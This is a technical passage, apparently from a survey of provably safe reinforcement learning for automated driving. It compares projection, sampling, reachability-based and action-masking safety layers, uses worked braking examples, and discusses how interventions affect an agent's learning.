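Wang and Althoff compared their layer with the barrier-function layer that Wang had published for motorways in 2022. They tested the older layer with random actions and planning horizons of 0.04, 0.4, 1.2, 2 and 4 seconds. As the horizon grew, the ego vehicle caused a collision or left the road in a larger share of runs. Their own layer had no such failures at any horizon they tested.

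One cause is that the older layer relies on the hard-braking assumption, which misses lane changes.

The second cause lies in the optimisation. In the condition v(1 + a/8) ≤ γh, the speed multiplies the acceleration. This is no problem for the next step, because the current speed is known. Several steps ahead, the speed depends on accelerations the optimiser is still choosing, so the problem is no longer convex. To keep it solvable, Wang and Althoff estimated the future states in advance and treated them as fixed, which makes the constraints only as accurate as those estimates.

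The comparison tested one barrier function design beyond the single step for which Wang had built it. It shows that a designer cannot expect a one-step method's guarantee to hold over a 2-second trajectory. It doesn't show that barrier functions in general become unsafe over longer horizons, and a better prediction might have removed some of the failures.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive safety filter plans a full sequence of controls that ends in a set of states known to be safe, but it tries to match only the agent's next action. In the braking example, it would choose −5.21 m/s² for the first 0.4 seconds and full braking after that. The car carries out the first part before the filter plans again.

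Wang and Althoff's layer differs by keeping the whole trajectory close to the agent's. That makes sense for their agent, which proposes 2 seconds of driving at a time. If the agent proposes only the next action, there is nothing to match after the first step, so the filter can use whichever escape maneuver allows the widest range of first actions.

If the filter's model is exact, the filter always has a solution at the next step, because the rest of the old sequence still works. Real cars never match the model exactly. Kochdumper and colleagues point out that for nonlinear systems, designers usually cannot write disturbances and measurement errors directly into the optimisation problem. The plan may then be safe for the model but not for every movement the real car could make.

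### Testing a sample of nearby plans

A safety layer can test many candidate plans and use the safe one closest to the agent's, instead of solving an optimisation problem. *Reachability-based Trajectory Safeguard (RTS)* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) does this for robots among stationary obstacles. The layer computes reachable sets for a simplified model that generates trajectories, and the robot then tracks the chosen trajectory. If no sampled plan is safe, the robot continues with its previous plan. Kochdumper and colleagues note that this approach can be computationally efficient for some systems.

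Sampling works well with safe sets of any shape, but it can miss the safe plans. In the braking example, safe values make up 23% of the range from −8 to 4 m/s². If the layer drew ten values at random, all ten would be unsafe about 7% of the time. If a plan consisted of ten such choices, and each had to fall in a safe range of that size, fewer than one random plan in two million would be safe.

Kochdumper and colleagues compared this sampling approach with their own projection method on a simulated drone flying through 100 tunnels full of obstacles. Both layers had to intervene in 5,078 of 5,760 time steps. The average correction to the drone's speed was 1.13 m/s with projection and 1.22 m/s with sampling. The difference of about 7% is modest, but the problem has only three controls, and sampling should do comparatively well with so few.

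### Computing the outcome of every action at once

Kochdumper and colleagues compute a single reachable set for all the actions the agent could take, and track which action leads to which part of it. They represent this set as a polynomial zonotope, a shape in which each point is a polynomial function of some parameters between −1 and 1. Some parameters represent the agent's choice of action, and others disturbances and errors.

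The braking example needs only one parameter for the choice. Write the acceleration as a = −2 + 6p, so that p = −1 means full braking and p = 1 means accelerating at 4 m/s². The distance needed to stop is then

d = 9.13 + 3.24p + 0.36p²

The car has 7.5 metres, so the safe actions are those with d ≤ 7.5. This gives p ≤ −0.535, or a ≤ −5.21 m/s², as before. If the stopping point is uncertain by 0.1 metres either way, the condition becomes d ≤ 7.4 and the limit falls to −5.42 m/s². The method builds this uncertainty into the constraint before finding the closest action.

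A car can avoid an obstacle by staying behind it, passing it on the left or right, or being beyond it, and each option gives a different inequality. The optimiser decides which inequality applies using variables that can only be 0 or 1. It can therefore compare passing on the left with staying behind in one calculation, whereas Wang and Althoff's layer has to choose a corridor first. Such mixed-integer problems can take very long to solve in the worst case, so for driving, Kochdumper and colleagues simplified the shapes and computed the reachable sets in advance.

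They tested the layer in 2,000 traffic scenarios, using SPOT to predict the other vehicles' motion. The agent had been trained without the layer and already drove well.

| Agent | Collisions | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|
| Without the safety layer | 10 (0.5%) | 1,907 (95.35%) |
| With the safety layer | 0 | 1,925 (96.25%) |

Solving the optimisation problem took 0.043 seconds on average. The protected agent reached slightly more goals than the unprotected one. In one case, the unprotected agent began a lane change too early and collided with a lorry, while the protected agent changed lanes a little later and reached its goal.

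The same team also ran the method on a small model race car with a laser scanner. They recorded the real car's behaviour to find bounds for the disturbances and sensor errors, which a proof needs in order to apply to a physical vehicle. The car drove into an obstacle without the layer, but steered past it and reached its goal when the layer was active. The optimisation averaged 0.14 seconds on the car's own computer. The experiment shows that the method works on real hardware, but the car's top speed was only 0.5 m/s, so it does not show that the method is ready for road speeds.

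The guarantee for the traffic scenarios covers only the 0.8-second planning horizon. A car at 30 m/s travels 24 metres in that time and needs 56 metres to stop at 8 m/s², so a plan could pass the check and still end just before an unavoidable crash. Kochdumper and colleagues suggest adding a fail-safe planner or requiring every plan to end in a safe final state. A year later, Wang and Althoff adopted the second solution and replaced the polynomial zonotopes with simpler shapes, so that their layer could compute reachable sets while running and be used during training.

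### Continuous actions at intersections

The methods in Wang and Althoff's survey that project continuous actions covered racing, car following and motorway driving, but not intersections. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have come closer to covering them.

Yu and colleagues apply a high-order barrier function to an agent at intersections without traffic lights. A group of neural networks estimates how uncertain the agent's decision is. The software tightens the safety constraint when uncertainty is high, then compares the agent's action with the corrected one and chooses between them. In simulation, this improved safety without slowing traffic. The method doesn't strictly guarantee safety, because the software may choose the uncorrected action. Its formula for how quickly the ego vehicle's distance to another vehicle changes also ignores the other vehicle's movement, which is a serious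 omission at a junction.

*Reachable Sets-based Trajectory Planning Combining Reinforcement Learning and iLQR* (2025) uses projection earlier in the process. Its agent chooses accelerations and turning rates, and the software corrects the resulting trajectory with reachable sets before a conventional optimiser refines it.

*DualShield* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a stronger safety check by using a Hamilton–Jacobi value function as the barrier function. This function accounts for the worst that another driver could do within set limits, so nobody has to invent a suitable formula. Computing it took about 3 hours on a grid of 41 million points, but the car can reuse the result. However, the planner is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan step by step, rather than a reinforcement learning agent.

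The task was a U-turn across oncoming traffic at a simulated quarter-scale junction. The two other drivers might give way, ignore the ego vehicle or accelerate to block it. In 100 trials, the ego vehicle always completed the turn and never collided. The same kind of planner with only a penalty for coming too close collided in 10% of trials. Another conventional planner never collided but never completed the turn.

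These results are good, but the method does not strictly guarantee safety. The value function covers only the next 1 second and treats each of the other vehicles separately. If the constraints for two vehicles conflict, the optimiser may violate them and incur a very large penalty instead of reporting that no solution exists. The software took 0.78 seconds per planning step, while the simulation advanced in steps of 0.1 seconds.

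Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee's work from November 2026 comes closer than any other study to a hard guarantee at an intersection. They train a group of agents, each of which chooses the speed and steering angle of one car. For every car, the safety layer predicts what would happen if all the cars braked to a standstill along their routes. The barrier function is the smallest gap that would occur before they had all stopped. The spare distance in the braking example is a simple case of the same idea.

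The layer predicts motion until every car has stopped, so if all the cars could brake safely a moment ago, they can still do so now. One-step barrier functions lack this guarantee and can leave a car with no safe action. Unlike a layer that switches to the stored manoeuvre, this one can choose a milder correction whenever one is enough. Each car computes its own correction, and the method divides responsibility for each pair's safety between the two cars. An exact check then confirms that the correction is safe before the car applies it.

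On maps of a real intersection and a real roundabout, the layer prevented all the collisions that the unprotected agents had caused, and the guarantee held at every step. The older filters that Xu and colleagues tested collided, lost their guarantee or resorted to full braking much more often. Compared with recordings of 1,264 human drivers covering 115 kilometres at a roundabout, the protected agents had a 14% shorter median travel time and no collisions.

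The proof assumes that every car is automated, cooperates and shares its position and route by radio without delay. A human driver who accelerates towards the conflict zone would violate that assumption, even while following every traffic rule. The proof also covers only the moments when the software updates, not the time between them, and assumes that the cars move exactly as the model predicts.

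Hard guarantees with continuous actions at intersections therefore exist in simulation for groups of connected, cooperating cars. No published test appears to have shown one for a reinforcement learning agent driving a single car among human drivers who may do anything legal. The necessary parts are available. Pek and colleagues' 2020 study verified planned trajectories in recorded city traffic, but it accepted or rejected them instead of projecting them, and the planners were not learning agents.

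Combining the parts would not remove the caution that limited the agents in Aachen. In the earlier example of two waiting cars, the ego vehicle could not clear the conflict zone in time even if it accelerated at 8 m/s² from the start, so the verified action closest to "go" is to stay still. Adding a right-of-way rule to the prediction would help this car more than giving it a finer choice of accelerations.

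## Limiting a continuous policy to safe actions before it chooses

Unlike projection, action masking takes effect before the agent chooses. For discrete actions this takes very little arithmetic. If π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives to action a in state s, the masked policy is

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, a′) π(a′ | s)

where φ is the safety function and the sum runs over the whole menu. The Aachen layer's action mask works this way.

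The safety layer cannot test the actions in a continuous range one by one, so it has to compute the whole set of safe actions, describe that set in a form the software can use, and then restrict the policy to it. Krasowski and colleagues add that the set has to be reasonably large, because an agent with only one or two options cannot explore and learn which actions work best.

### Rescaling the range of actions

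In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues propose shrinking the full range of actions until it fits the safe range. If the full range runs from a_min to a_max and the safe range from l to u, a proposal a becomes

ã = l + (a − a_min)(u − l) / (a_max − a_min)

In the earlier braking example, the ego vehicle drives at 10 m/s, 7.5 metres from a blocked conflict zone, and its safe accelerations run from −8 to −5.21 m/s². Suppose the full range is −8 to 8 m/s². A proposal of −1 m/s² lies 7/16 of the way up the full range, so it becomes about −6.78 m/s², which is 7/16 of the way up the safe range.

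Unlike projection, rescaling also changes proposals that were already safe, for example from −6 m/s² to −7.65 m/s². The agent therefore has to learn that the same output leads to different accelerations in different states.

Krasowski and colleagues restrict their method to cases where the full range of actions and the safe range are boxes with the same centre. A box limits each control separately, for example by setting one range for acceleration and another for steering angle. The braking example doesn't meet this restriction, because the full range is centred at 0 and the safe range at about −6.6. The formula still produces safe actions there, since it maps the ends of the full range to the ends of the safe range. But a layer that enforced the common centre would have to shrink the safe range until it was centred at 0, which would leave no actions in the braking example. If the safe accelerations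 instead ran from −8 to 2 m/s², only those from −2 to 2 would remain, and the car could no longer brake hard.

Even without a common centre, boxes exclude some safe actions when the safe range of one control depends on the other. Suppose the car can safely accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction, so that the safe set is a disc. The largest box inside the disc covers 64% of its area and limits braking to 5.7 m/s². A box that included full braking would allow no steering.

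### Tests on simulated roads

Rescaling has worked well in a driving simulator. In *Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen use the same formula without requiring a common centre. Their agent chooses a target speed and a target position across the road on a three-lane motorway. In each state, the software limits both to ranges that should prevent collisions under worst-case assumptions the researchers consider reasonable.

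They trained each kind of agent ten times. The agents with these limits never crashed in the evaluation drives, even at the start of training, and their performance levelled off after about 200,000 steps. Agents without the limits took about 800,000 steps to level off, never completely stopped crashing, and never performed as well.

The formula can produce an unsafe action if the proposed action is outside the full range. This can happen because learning agents usually draw their actions from a normal distribution, which has no upper or lower limit. In the braking example, a proposal of 10 m/s² would become an unsafe −4.86 m/s². De Cooman and colleagues therefore use a distribution that cannot produce values outside the full range.

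The idea of limiting a driving network's output in each state is older than Krasowski and colleagues' survey. *Sample-Specific Output Constraints for Neural Networks* (2020) describes a car-following controller whose final layer keeps the acceleration within a safe interval that can change at every step.

However, there have been few tests in realistic driving simulators. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2025) found no earlier work that used a high-fidelity simulator to benchmark masks that depend on the car's current state.

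### Three masks for convex sets

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extended masking from boxes to other convex sets. They present three methods.

The ray mask draws a line from the centre c of the safe set through the agent's proposal. It then moves the proposal towards c along this line:

ã = c + (d_safe / d_full)(a − c)

Here d_safe and d_full are the distances from c to the edges of the safe set and the full set, measured in the direction of the proposal. The mask works for any convex set whose centre and edge the software can compute.

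The generator mask requires a zonotope, a shape defined by a centre and a list of vectors called generators. It contains every point you can reach by multiplying each generator by a number between −1 and 1 and adding the results to the centre. The agent chooses these numbers instead of the controls. Three generators can form a regular hexagon, which would cover 83% of the disc in the example above and could include full braking. The agent would then choose three numbers to set two controls.

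The distributional mask is the closest equivalent of discrete masking. It sets the probability density to zero outside the safe set and scales up the rest:

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Z

where Z is the total probability that the original policy gave to the safe set. This is called truncating the policy.

The table shows what projection and the first two masks would do to several proposed actions in the braking example. With a single control, the generator mask amounts to linear rescaling.

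| Proposal (m/s²) | Projection | Linear rescaling or generator mask | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7 | −7.00 | −7.83 | −7.00 |
| −6 | −6.00 | −7.65 | −6.55 |
| −1 | −5.21 | −6.78 | −6.07 |
| 4 | −5.21 | −5.91 | −5.59 |
| 8 | −5.21 | −5.21 | −5.21 |

Unlike projection, the masks keep the last three proposals distinct. The table has no column for the truncated policy because that policy draws a safe action at random instead of converting a proposal.

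### What masking does to the gradient

Algorithms such as PPO adjust the network along a gradient, the direction of change that makes successful actions more likely. A mask changes how likely each action is, so it can also change the gradient.

Stolz and colleagues prove that PPO can use the gradient of the original proposal with the ray mask, because how much the mask shrinks the distances depends on the safe set and not on the network's parameters. The generator mask usually needs its own gradient formula because several combinations of numbers can produce the same action. The ordinary gradient is correct if there are as many generators as controls and the generators point in independent directions.

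Truncation adds a term to the gradient:

∇ log π_m(a | s) = ∇ log π(a | s) − ∇ log Z

The extra term is hard to compute for most shapes, so the 2024 study left it out. This can be harmful, as the braking example shows. Suppose the network's distribution has a mean of −1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 2 m/s². Only 1.7% of its probability lies in the safe range, and actions drawn from the truncated policy average −5.9 m/s². If the agent tries −5.5 m/s² and this turns out better than expected, it should learn to brake a little less hard. The full gradient raises the mean accordingly, but without the extra term the gradient lowers it, because −5.5 is far below the network's mean of −1.

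### Experiments with the three masks

Stolz and colleagues tested PPO with these masks on four simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. In the first, the agent had to steer a point around an obstacle, and on average 70% of the action space was safe. The average score was 19 with the generator mask, −14 with truncation, −20 with the ray mask and −71 without a mask. Scores varied by about 20 points in either direction, so the masks' advantage over the unmasked agent is more certain than the ranking among them.

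The other tasks were to stabilise a quadrotor in two and in three dimensions, and to make a robot walk within a power limit. On the quadrotors, only about a quarter of the action space was safe. The masked agents scored higher than the unmasked one, but about the same as an agent whose unsafe actions the software replaced with random safe ones. The optimiser often found no solution when the researchers used boxes to describe the two-dimensional quadrotor's safe set, which supports using more flexible shapes.

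The ray mask did best on the walking robot. The researchers left truncation out of that test because it was about 170 times slower there than unmasked training. The ray mask took 2.7 times as long as unmasked training, and the generator mask took 1.6 times as long.

Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026) return to the weaknesses of truncation in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*. When the safe set is a box, they compute Z exactly. For other convex sets, they estimate it using a box inside the set, a box around it, or a combination of the two. These boxes affect only learning, because the agent still draws its actions from the true safe set.

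They tested two learning algorithms on two obstacle tasks and a quadrotor task, but this study had no driving test either. Agents that ignored the truncation when updating the network mostly failed to learn, while agents with the corrected calculation generally did much better. On the quadrotor task, however, one uncorrected version of PPO scored slightly higher than the corresponding corrected versions.

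*Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (July 2026) presents a mapping for convex sets of allowed actions that does not use truncation. It computes a point inside the set and maps the policy's output around that point. An earlier mapping required zero to be an allowed action, which would exclude the braking example.

### When the safe actions form separate pieces

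At an intersection, the ego vehicle may be safe only if it either goes first or stays behind. Suppose it is travelling at 10 m/s, is 10 metres from a conflict zone, and has to travel 18 metres to clear it. Another car could reach the zone in 1.6 seconds. The ego vehicle can brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 4 m/s². If it holds a constant acceleration, it stops before the zone with any value from −8 to −5 m/s² and clears the zone in time with any value from about 1.6 to 4 m/s². The values between these two ranges are unsafe.

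Linear rescaling and the ray and generator masks need a single convex set, so the layer must keep one range and discard the other. If it always keeps the braking range, the agent can never learn to go first. De Cooman and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for a car that could pass an obstacle on either side.

Truncation can keep both ranges. Stolz and colleagues (2026) give each range a weight wᵢ equal to its share of the total safe probability, pick a range at random according to these weights, and draw an action from it. If the network's distribution has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3 m/s², the agent in the example would go first 83% of the time and brake 17% of the time. Training can shift these weights.

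The researchers proposed this method but did not test it in their learning experiments. Some learning algorithms reward a policy's entropy, which measures how random the policy is. The published formula for this entropy needs a correction because it adds up the entropies of the pieces without multiplying each by its weight.

Other researchers train the network to handle separate pieces. In *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024) first train one network to generate all the allowed actions in a state from an abstract input. A second network then learns which input to choose. The method outperformed projection and several other methods on a robot arm task and a path-planning task, especially when the model of allowed actions was only approximate.

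Theile and colleagues do not aim for guaranteed safety, which would be difficult when the safe actions form separate ranges. The output of an ordinary network changes continuously with its input, so if one input produces −6 m/s² and another produces 2 m/s², some inputs in between must produce the unsafe values between those two accelerations. A safety layer would still have to check every output.

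*ShardNet* (2026) avoids this problem by using a network to select a piece and a final layer to project the output onto that piece. Every output is therefore allowed if the pieces are correct and at least one exists.

The parking planner *HOPE* (2024) instead uses a mask that gives, for each steering angle, the longest step the car can take without a collision. This mask can allow routes to the left and right of an obstacle while blocking the one straight ahead. It suits parking better than an intersection, where the car may have to keep moving to get clear.

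### Very small and empty sets

If the car in the braking example has only 6.3 metres left at 10 m/s, its safe accelerations range from −8 to −7.88 m/s². Rescaling maps every proposed acceleration into that range, so the agent's choice makes almost no difference and the agent can learn little from the result.

Truncation has numerical problems with such sets. With the same normal distribution as before (mean −1, standard deviation 2), only about one draw in 17,000 would be safe. For a single interval, a formula can produce a safe draw directly. For more complicated sets, the simplest method is rejection sampling, which draws actions until one is safe. *Efficient Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Acceptance-Rejection Method and Augmented MDPs* (Hung, Sun and Hsieh, 2025) uses it for sets of any shape, but sampling could take arbitrarily long.

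Stolz and colleagues stop after a fixed number of attempts, 100 in their timing tests, and switch to a random walk inside the set. This works for convex sets. For other shapes, they recommend a fallback action known to be safe, although this biases learning. On a road, the start of the stored fail-safe manoeuvre could serve as that action.

Masking cannot work if the set of safe actions is empty, because the rescaling formula has no limits to use and truncation would divide by zero. The computed set can be empty even when the true set contains the start of the stored manoeuvre, if the optimiser fails or no box fits inside the true set. The calculation might also finish too late. A masked agent therefore needs a stored manoeuvre as much as any other agent.

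### How masking compares with projection

Masking generally requires more computation than projection because the layer has to describe a set of safe actions before every decision, even if the agent would have chosen a safe one. Projection can check the agent's proposed action first and search for an alternative only if the check fails.

Masking can also make more safe actions unavailable than projection does. A mask with a simple shape must fit inside the true safe set, and the agent can never use the safe actions outside it. Projection can in principle reach every safe action. In the disc example, it would keep the whole disc, while the largest box keeps 64% and the hexagon 83%. This advantage shrinks when the projection method also simplifies the safe set, as Wang and Althoff's motorway layer does. In the braking example, both approaches keep the full range from −8 to −5.21 m/s².

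A truncated policy differs little from projection after training. Stolz and colleagues evaluate their trained agents using the most probable safe action. For a normal distribution, this is the safe action closest to the network's mean, where deviations count more in controls with a smaller standard deviation. If the mean is −1 m/s² in the braking example, the car brakes at 5.21 m/s², as it would with projection, and stops with no spare distance. With linear rescaling, it would brake at 6.78 m/s² and stop about 0.7 metres before the zone.

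## How safety interventions affect learning

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the outcomes of its actions, but with a safety layer, the car can carry out a different action from the one the agent proposed. In the earlier braking example, where the ego vehicle has to stop before a conflict zone, only accelerations from −8 to −5.21 m/s² are safe. Suppose the agent proposes −1 m/s², projection changes this to −5.21 m/s², and the car stops in time. If a good reward follows, the designer has to decide which action the learning algorithm should credit.

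### Four ways to record a step

The training software stores each step as a record of the state, an action, the reward and the next state. The next state always comes from the executed action. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues describes four options for recording the action and reward.

| Record | Action stored in the example | Reward stored | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −1 m/s² | As earned | On-policy algorithms |
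| Proposed action with penalty | −1 m/s² | Reduced by a penalty for the intervention | On-policy and off-policy algorithms |
| Executed action | −5.21 m/s² | As earned | Off-policy algorithms |
| Both (two records) | −1 m/s² and −5.21 m/s² | With the penalty for −1, as earned for −5.21 | Off-policy algorithms |

On-policy algorithms such as PPO assume that every recorded action came from the current policy, and they use the probability that the network gave each action to adjust the network. If the network would hardly ever have chosen −5.21 m/s² itself, a batch full of such actions distorts the update. Off-policy algorithms, such as deep Q-networks (DQN), estimate how much reward follows from each action in each state, so they can learn from actions that came from another source, including a safety layer.

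The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more firmly that the critic, the network that estimates these rewards, should learn from the executed action, because otherwise it assigns outcomes to actions that never happened. That is true if the critic is meant to describe the car alone, but the designer can also treat the layer as part of the environment. The critic then learns what happens when the agent selects −1 m/s², and its estimates are consistent as long as the layer stays the same. If someone later removes the layer, those estimates are wrong.

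Masking a discrete set of actions avoids the problem, since the agent can only propose actions that the car will carry out. With continuous rescaling, the record should hold the agent's original output, because rescaling changes nearly every action.

### Where the executed actions pile up

Interventions also change which actions the agent tries. Suppose the network's proposals in the braking example follow a normal distribution with a mean of −1 m/s² and a standard deviation of 2 m/s², so that about 98% of them are unsafe. Projection changes all the unsafe proposals to −5.21 m/s², the edge of the safe range, so the agent learns almost nothing about braking harder. Replacement with the stored fail-safe manoeuvre changes them all to −8 m/s², so the agent gets plenty of experience with full braking but little with milder braking.

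Replacing the same proposals with random safe actions spreads them evenly between −8 and −5.21 m/s². The agent explores the whole safe range but has less opportunity to use what it has already learned.

With projection, the pile-up also removes information that the agent needs to improve. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* calls this action aliasing. Proposals of −1, 0 and 4 m/s² all produce the same braking and the same reward, so an accurate critic gives them the same value. Many algorithms improve a policy by moving its action in the direction that raises the critic's value. Here the value is flat, so the update doesn't move the action towards −6 m/s², even if that would be better. With several controls, the agent loses this signal only in the direction perpendicular to the edge of the safe set, and it can still learn to move along the edge, for example by steering differently.

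A critic that is slightly wrong may do less harm than a perfect one, because its errors can leave some slope to follow.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

h = w (a − ã)²

where a is the proposed action, ã the executed one, and w a weight that the designer chooses. With w = 1, the penalties for −1, 0 and 4 m/s² are about 18, 27 and 85, so the agent can tell that −1 m/s² is closest to being safe. A constant penalty would separate safe proposals from unsafe ones but would not show which way to move.

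In principle, a well-trained agent can avoid a penalty on projection by proposing −5.21 m/s² itself, with the same result. In practice, an agent that samples its actions at random will keep some distance from the edge of the safe range to avoid the penalty. The Aachen layer's penalty instead discourages the agent from getting into situations where every regular action fails verification.

### A benchmark on two simple tasks

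Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a quadrotor steady in a vertical plane. They used three off-policy algorithms (DQN, TD3 and SAC) and two versions of PPO, one with discrete actions and one with continuous actions. They trained each configuration with ten different random seeds. All the safety layers used the same precomputed set of safe states, so differences in performance came from how each layer changed the agent's actions.

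None of the protected agents broke a safety limit, while unprotected agents did so even after their performance had levelled off. The protected agents also learned about as fast as the others, or faster.

On the quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the most reward on average when the agents learned from their proposed actions without a penalty. It also intervened less often than projection. The published intervention rates for masking are not comparable, because they measure the size of the safe set instead of counting corrections. Projection also needed a fallback, because small numerical errors sometimes left the optimiser without a solution.

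Adding a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions with both replacement and projection. Agents with the penalty outperformed the average unprotected agent. Recording the executed action helped projection but hurt replacement, probably because replacement changes actions more.

Whether the agent learned from the actions it proposed or the actions that were executed mattered most for PPO. On the pendulum, discrete PPO with projection still needed corrections in 28% of steps after training if it had learned from executed actions, compared with 3% if it had learned from proposed actions and zero if it had learned from proposed actions with a penalty. TD3 and DQN needed no corrections after training, even when they had learned from executed actions.

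Krasowski and colleagues think the results are likely to transfer to real systems, because engineers often describe a complex system with a simple model plus disturbances. This argument is good for the safety check but weaker for the ranking of learning methods. In both tasks, the best state is also safe, so an agent that learns to balance well no longer needs the safety layer. But at an intersection, the goal is on the far side of the conflict zone, so the agent has to drive through the area where the layer is most restrictive.

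Random replacement also requires a description of the whole safe set, which a traffic layer may be unable to compute in time. Even with that description, a car that picks random safe accelerations would be unpleasant to ride in and hard for other drivers to predict. Krasowski and colleagues themselves call for comparisons on more complex tasks.

### Penalties that are hard to tune

The success of a simple constant penalty has not carried over to every task. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) tried several values in a simulated task in which a small robot drives to buttons among moving obstacles. A penalty of 0.01 per intervention had no effect on how often the safety layer intervened. A penalty of 0.1 made the agent put avoiding interventions above everything else, and its performance fell sharply.

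Traffic results are mixed too. In Wang's motorway study, a penalty for corrections made the agent reach its goal less often in recorded traffic but more often in a simulator where other cars reacted.

Thumm and colleagues therefore reduce interventions without changing the reward. Their safety layer checks the robot's movement several times during each action, so it may approve the start of an action and then interrupt it with a fail-safe stop. To prevent this, the software first tests the complete action followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the test fails, it changes the action before the robot starts to move, using either proactive replacement, which tries random actions until one passes, or proactive projection, which looks for a target close to the one the agent chose. If neither finds an action that passes, the robot carries out a neutral action and relies on the original safety layer,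 so the safety guarantee still holds.

In the navigation tasks, proactive projection greatly reduced the number of fail-safe stops with only a small loss in performance. Proactive replacement did less well because the actions it sampled at random were often unsafe.

The researchers also trained a robot arm to reach for targets near a moving person. Replacement and projection both cut fail-safe interventions by a factor of about ten. On this task, replacement did not reduce performance, and projection reduced it only slightly. An agent that instead learned to keep interventions below a limit never found a good policy, even after exhaustive tuning.

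A road version would gain less if its safety layer already tested whole actions. The Aachen layer does this, so it intervenes only when no regular action passes the test. Choosing earlier among those unsafe actions cannot prevent the intervention.

### Sending gradients through the safety layer

The designer can also make the layer part of the policy and tell the learning algorithm exactly how it changes each action. This requires a differentiable safeguard, meaning a layer for which the software can calculate how much the executed action would change if the proposed one changed slightly. The learning signal for the proposed action is then

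∂r/∂a = (∂r/∂ã)(∂ã/∂a)

where r is the reward, including the effect of the action on the next state. The last factor belongs to the safety layer. In the braking example, projection makes it zero for every proposal above −5.21 m/s², because all of them lead to the same executed action. The action aliasing therefore remains, but it now appears in the layer's derivative instead of the critic. With the ray mask, which moves proposals towards the centre of the safe set, the factor is about 0.1 for the same proposals. The agent gets a weak signal instead of none.

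*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* proves that the best achievable result is the same whether the designer treats projection as part of the policy or part of the environment. For some algorithms with random policies, the training updates are also identical. The choice matters for deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state. In experiments, aliasing did more harm when projection was part of the policy, but with suitable corrections this approach could match or beat treating projection as part of the environment.

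In *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025) add a differentiable simulator. Their algorithm, SHAC, can calculate how the reward depends on each action instead of estimating this from many trials. They tested it on a pendulum, a quadrotor and a household energy system, with ten runs of each configuration.

On the quadrotor, where a return closer to zero is better, SHAC's return was −157 without a safety layer, −251 with the ray mask and −333 with projection. Adding a term to the training objective that pulls the proposed action towards the executed one raised the return with projection to about the level reached without a layer. On the pendulum, which has only one control, two of ten runs with plain projection never converged, compared with one of ten with the added term and one of ten without a layer.

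The layer's effect depended heavily on the algorithm. Walter and colleagues trained PPO without information about the layer, and with projection it improved from −1,710 to −402 on the quadrotor. On the pendulum, SAC worsened from −14 to −1,083. Walter and colleagues believe SAC performs badly when its actions are changed without that information because its updates depend on the probability of the chosen action.

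In the pendulum task, the calculations for projection made training 4.5 to 5 times slower, and those for the ray mask made it 7.5 to 10 times slower. The ray mask, like the other methods that need the safe actions to form one connected set, does not suit an intersection where the car must either go first or stay behind. None of the three tasks involved traffic.

### Switching the layer on and off

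The 2020 lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues provides the most direct evidence from driving on how agents come to rely on a safety layer. They used PPO to train agents on recorded motorway traffic with and without the layer, then tested each agent both ways. Some agents used an MLP, a neural network that bases each decision on the current state alone, and others used an LSTM, which also has a memory of earlier steps. The table shows how often each agent reached its goal and how often it caused a collision.

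| Agent | Tested without the layer | Tested with the layer |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, trained without the layer | 95.0% / 1.3% | about 87% / 0% |
| MLP, trained without the layer | 97.1% / 0.8% | about 87% / 0% |
| LSTM, trained with the layer | about 70% / 23% | 87.5% / 0% |
| MLP, trained with the layer | about 36% / 27% | 75.4% / 0% |

The agents trained with the safety layer drove badly without it. Krasowski and colleagues explain that these agents had never experienced dangerous situations or the resulting penalties. If the layer always masks a dangerous lane change, the agent never tries it, so training never lowers the network's score for it. Without the mask, the car may then change lanes into another vehicle.

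When tested with the layer, agents trained without it performed as well as the best agent trained with it. Training with the layer did not improve final performance on this task.

The safety layer reduced training from three million steps to one million, partly because it narrowed the agent's exploration. At the start of training, agents with the layer changed lanes about once per 12-second scenario, while agents without it changed lanes about five times. Both groups eventually made about one lane change every five scenarios.

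The protected agents needed only a third as many training steps, but training took longer overall because each step was much slower. Krasowski and colleagues report 5.46 seconds per training step with the layer and 0.112 seconds without it, a ratio of 49. They also state that training with the layer took 16 times as much computation, which agrees with the other figures if the factor of 16 refers to complete training runs.

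### Should the agent train with the layer?

For a developer who trains in simulation, the motorway results favour adding the safety layer after training. The guarantee applies as soon as the layer is on, and crashes during simulated training injure no one. Kochdumper and colleagues' motorway agent, which had also trained without its layer, reached slightly more goals once they switched the layer on.

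Walter and colleagues argue for training with the layer, because an agent trained without it may come to depend on actions that the layer will later block, and may never learn a safe alternative. If an agent has learned to cross a junction by taking small gaps, and the layer rejects them all, the car stops and the agent has no other way to cross. Training with the layer would at least give it a chance to find one, such as approaching more slowly so that it can use a larger gap.

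This could explain why adding the layer later looks so good in the motorway results. A car that cannot change lanes on a motorway can usually keep driving, whereas a rejected action at an intersection can stop the journey altogether. The recorded motorway drivers also changed lanes in only about one in ten scenarios.

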